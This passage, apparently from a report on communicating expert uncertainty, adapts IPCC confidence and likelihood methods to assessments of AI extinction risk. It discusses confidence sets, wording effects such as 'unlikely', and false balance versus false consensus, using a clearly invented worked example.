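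Bradley, Helgeson and Hill illustrate this with an invented example about the chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than 6°C. The small set contains two distributions. One gives the event almost no chance and the other just under 10%, which supports reporting "0 to 10%" with medium confidence. The larger set adds three distributions, one of which gives the event a 20% chance, and supports also reporting "0 to 20%" with high confidence. The two statements are compatible because a wider range is easier to be confident about.

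Suppose the experts fall into two camps, one at 0.1% and the other at 25%. If the assessor finds one camp more plausible, she can report that camp's figure with medium confidence and a range of 0.1% to 25% with high confidence. If she can't choose between them, both figures belong in the smallest set, and she can't report a range narrower than 0.1% to 25% at any confidence level.

The high-confidence range is thus the same whichever camp she favours, which is an advantage. But "0.1% to 25%" misleadingly looks like a continuous range in which 10% is a good guess, although nobody on the panel believes 10%. A panel spread evenly across the range would produce the same report.

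The IPCC already publishes ranges wide enough to cover rival studies. Dethier describes how the sixth report estimated the warming that people caused up to the decade 2010–2019. Three studies gave 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C, and the IPCC used 0.8–1.3°C, which covers all three. Each study had presented its range as a 5–95% interval, but the IPCC called its wider one only "likely". The studies had used different statistical methods, so their intervals did not mean the same thing. The result is still informative because any value between 0.94°C and 1.17°C falls within all three ranges. With camps at 0.1% and 25%, there may be no value that everyone accepts.

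### What the model recommends for a decision

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill designed their model for decision makers, using earlier work by Hill. When more is at stake, a decision maker should require more confidence and therefore consider a larger set of probabilities. A best guess about the chance of meeting an inspector might be enough for her to decide against buying a bus ticket, but she would want a more cautious estimate before approving a nuclear plant near a town.

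Suppose that a set of precautions would certainly prevent extinction, and that extinction would be 100 times as bad as the cost of the precautions. If we count that cost as 1, the expected loss without the precautions is 0.1 if the sceptics are right and 25 if the worried camp is right. A decision maker who considered only the sceptics' estimate would reject the precautions. If she considered both estimates and chose the option whose worst expected result is least bad, she would take them, because a loss of 1 is smaller than an expected loss of 25. Under the model, she would normally consider both, because the stakes are about as high as they can be.

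This rule is very cautious because it lets the most worried expert in the set determine the decision, even if a hundred others disagree. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill mention a milder rule that takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected results. In this example, she should still pay if she gives the worst result more than about 4% of the weight. With stakes this lopsided, the important choice is whether to include the 25% estimate in the set.

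The model also shows that choosing a single confidence level to publish is partly a value judgement, because different readers need different levels. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill therefore recommend that IPCC authors report some findings at more than one level, and that policymakers help choose the levels. They found no case of the IPCC giving two confidence levels for the same range of outcomes.

### Can anyone rank the camps?

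In *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, Harris argues that the IPCC could not use this model coherently. The main difficulty is explaining where the sets come from. The model makes sense if the probabilities are meant as objective chances, like those of a fair die. Confidence is then how sure the authors are that the true chance lies in the set. But the distributions in climate research mostly describe gaps in knowledge rather than physical randomness. The same is true of estimates of AI catastrophe.

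If the probabilities are instead degrees of belief, each should take account of all the available evidence. Harris points out that climate scientists have rarely produced even one such distribution for a quantity, let alone a family of them. Most published distributions draw on a single line of evidence, such as ancient climates or recent temperatures. On this view, sorting these partial results into sets would produce arbitrary ranges that represent nobody's opinion.

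That objection is weaker for a panel on AI. An expert who answers 25% is presumably reporting what she believes after considering everything she knows. Her answer is then a complete judgement, however shaky, and an assessor has many such judgements to use.

Harris's other objection is much more serious here. The model requires authors to rank the distributions by plausibility, and Harris knows of no principled way to do so when all of them are consistent with the evidence. The two camps disagree about exactly this ranking. A team of sceptics would put 0.1% in the smallest set, a worried team would put 25% there, and each could describe its result as "medium confidence". Bradley, Helgeson and Hill concede the related problem that two teams may not mean the same thing by "high confidence", and they call for a common scale, but Harris doubts that anyone could construct one.

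The model is therefore most useful to an AI assessor in its least ambitious form. She can publish the range that covers both camps, say that there is no agreed way to narrow it, and show where the estimates fall within it.

### What readers hear in "unlikely"

Readers also infer agreement from words meant only to describe probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, that compared negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small possibility". Positive terms draw attention to the chance that something will happen, and negative terms to the chance that it won't.

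In one experiment, 481 people in Britain read climate forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They understood both phrases to mean a probability of roughly 20%. They then imagined a scientist using the phrase at a round-table discussion. Of those who read "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues and 22% thought the scientist agreed. For "there is a small possibility", the figures were 22% for disagreement and 47% for agreement.

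The participants also saw a chart of sea-level projections and chose a rise that fit the phrase they were given. With "unlikely", 60% picked a value that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". They apparently took "unlikely" to mean that no evidence supported the outcome.

Juanchich and colleagues suspected that the imagined discussion might have made people think of a quarrel, so they repeated the comparison with newspaper headlines. Participants estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with each forecast. The positive wording again raised the estimates, by a lot for a forecast about temperature in Australia but only a little for one about rainfall in Africa. The effect also weakened when a forecast went beyond what participants expected, so its size evidently depends on the subject.

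Restating a low probability as a high probability of the opposite outcome doesn't reliably help. When 802 people read forecasts attributed to the IPCC, they saw less consensus behind statements that warming would "likely" not reach 3°C, or was "unlikely" to, than behind statements that gave "a small probability" or a "10–33%" probability of reaching it.

These findings suggest that the wording of an AI assessment could mislead readers about how much experts agree. All ten experts on the split panel would accept "AI extinction is unlikely" in the official sense of "unlikely", yet many readers would conclude that scientists disagree about it. If the assessment instead said "there is a small probability of AI extinction", readers would see more agreement, even though the ten experts differ enormously about how small the probability is.

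Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive terms so that uncertainty doesn't make climate science look more disputed than it is. That advice suits a subject where scientists largely agree. On a subject where they don't, a phrase that raises perceived consensus could do harm. An AI assessor would do better to use numbers for the probabilities and to describe the disagreement in a sentence of its own, so that readers don't have to guess at it from an adjective. (Nobody should assume that the results carry over unchanged. The participants were members of the British public reading about the weather and the sea, and ministers reading about AI may react differently.)

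Confidence levels also affect how people, even experts, interpret likelihood terms. Kause and colleagues asked their IPCC authors what range of probabilities they would give for "very unlikely", which officially means 0 to 10%. When the term came with high confidence, 42% of the ranges fell within the official one. With medium confidence, only 20% did, and the upper and lower figures both moved towards 50%. An assessor who adds "medium confidence" to a small risk to sound modest may therefore make the risk sound larger.

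### One claim, three ratings

Suppose an assessment has to rate agreement on the claim "the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is above 1%". Seven of its ten authors endorse the claim. A search finds 1,000 papers, of which 40 support the claim, 10 reject it and 950 take no position, so 80% of the papers with a position are in favour. In private estimates of that chance, the median was 0.1% among forecasters and 25% among AI safety researchers.

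The IPCC has no numerical cut-offs for agreement, so the assessor sets her own. She calls agreement high if at least 80% support the claim, medium from 60% up to 80%, and low below 60%. She rates the evidence as limited because most of it is theoretical argument.

| What she counts | Support | Agreement | What the IPCC's rules for pairs allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 7 of 10 | Medium | No rule for this combination |
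| Papers with a position | 40 of 50 | High | A confidence level if possible |
| Communities, by their medians | 1 of 2 | Low | The two ratings only |

The same experts, papers and claim could lead to two different ratings. An assessor who counted papers, and overlooked the rule about poorly understood causes, could publish "the chance is above 1% (medium confidence)". If she counted communities instead, she would publish "limited evidence, low agreement". A minister might reasonably fund a new safety agency after reading the first rating but wait for more research after reading the second.

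Small changes would also alter the ratings. If one more author accepted the claim, author agreement would be high. If a coder moved a single paper from support to rejection, literature agreement would fall to 78% and become medium. Lowering the threshold in the claim from 1% to 0.05% would put both medians above it and raise community agreement from low to high. The last change is the most troubling because someone could make it while only trying to tidy the wording.

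None of the three ratings is a mistake. The author count describes the people responsible for the assessment, the paper count describes what researchers have chosen to publish, and the medians describe how far apart two ways of approaching the question are. Since they answer different questions, the assessor shouldn't average them or pick the one in the middle. She can report all three, for example like this:

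> Experts disagree about whether AI has more than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the evidence is limited. Seven of this assessment's ten authors think the chance is above 1%. Of 1,000 papers reviewed, 40 support that view, 10 reject it and 950 take no position. The median estimate among 60 forecasters was 0.1%, with half of the estimates between 0.02% and 0.5%. Among 40 AI safety researchers, the median was 25%, with half between 10% and 40%. Neither group had seen the other's estimates. Both groups expect AI to outperform people at most kinds of work by 2100, but they disagree about whether such systems would act against human survival and whether people could stop them. We give no confidence level or likelihood because the processes that could lead to extinction are poorly understood.

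The statement names the source of the dispute, which in this invented case the assessor found by asking for conditional forecasts, and it uses no average or likelihood word. She could also rate the shared expectation about AI's abilities as its own finding, with high community agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to evaluate a finding separately from any finding it depends on, and suggest this particularly for severe outcomes that depend on an uncertain cause.

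At about 140 words, the statement is too long for a summary headline. If an editor allows two sentences, they should probably give the community medians and the reason for the gap: "Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 range from about 0.1% among forecasters to about 25% among AI safety researchers. The groups expect similar progress in AI but disagree about whether people could keep control of it." The author and paper counts can move to the chapter, since they depend heavily on who was appointed and who chose to publish.

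### False balance and false consensus

Putting two medians side by side can make a minor dispute look like a deep one. Climate scientists were already worried about this in 2001, when they asked in the *Working Group II* volume of the IPCC's third assessment report how to describe uncertainty so that "areas of slight disagreement do not become equated with paradigmatic disputes". Someone assessing AI risk runs a similar risk of *false balance*, giving a marginal view the same prominence as a widely held one.

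Suppose the forecasters in the statement numbered 95 and the safety researchers five. The two medians would be unchanged, and a reader who saw only them would think opinion was evenly split. Publishing the size of each group corrects this, but readers may then treat the larger group as more likely to be right. Keith's warning applies here, because 95 people using one method may have made only one judgement between them. The assessor should therefore say briefly what qualifies each group, such as a forecasting record or years of research on AI systems.

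Reporting two camps can also suggest polarization where there is none. Answers to the AI Impacts survey, for example, had a single peak, so an assessor who reported only the medians of the most sceptical and most worried groups would leave out the many researchers in between. If a broad survey exists, the assessor should print its distribution next to the figures for the separate communities.

*False consensus* is the opposite error. An assessor creates it by publishing whichever of several ratings shows the most agreement, or by wording a claim vaguely enough for everyone to accept. In the worked case, "high agreement" would accurately describe the 50 papers but would be very misleading about what experts think. If sceptics had written most of the papers, the same method would have produced high agreement that the risk is below 1%.

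Which error is worse depends partly on what the reader has to decide. A false consensus that the risk is negligible might stop a government from preparing, and a false consensus that it is large might lead to expensive rules with little benefit. False balance is more likely to cause delay, because officials who believe experts are evenly split can always wait for them to agree.

Assessors still have good reason to err on the side of showing a split. Readers who see the size and qualifications of each camp can decide for themselves to discount the smaller one, but they cannot recover a disagreement that the assessor left out by reporting only "high agreement". This argument works only if the assessor gives the numbers. Without them, "experts are divided" is no more informative than "low agreement", because readers can't tell whether there are five dissenters or fifty.
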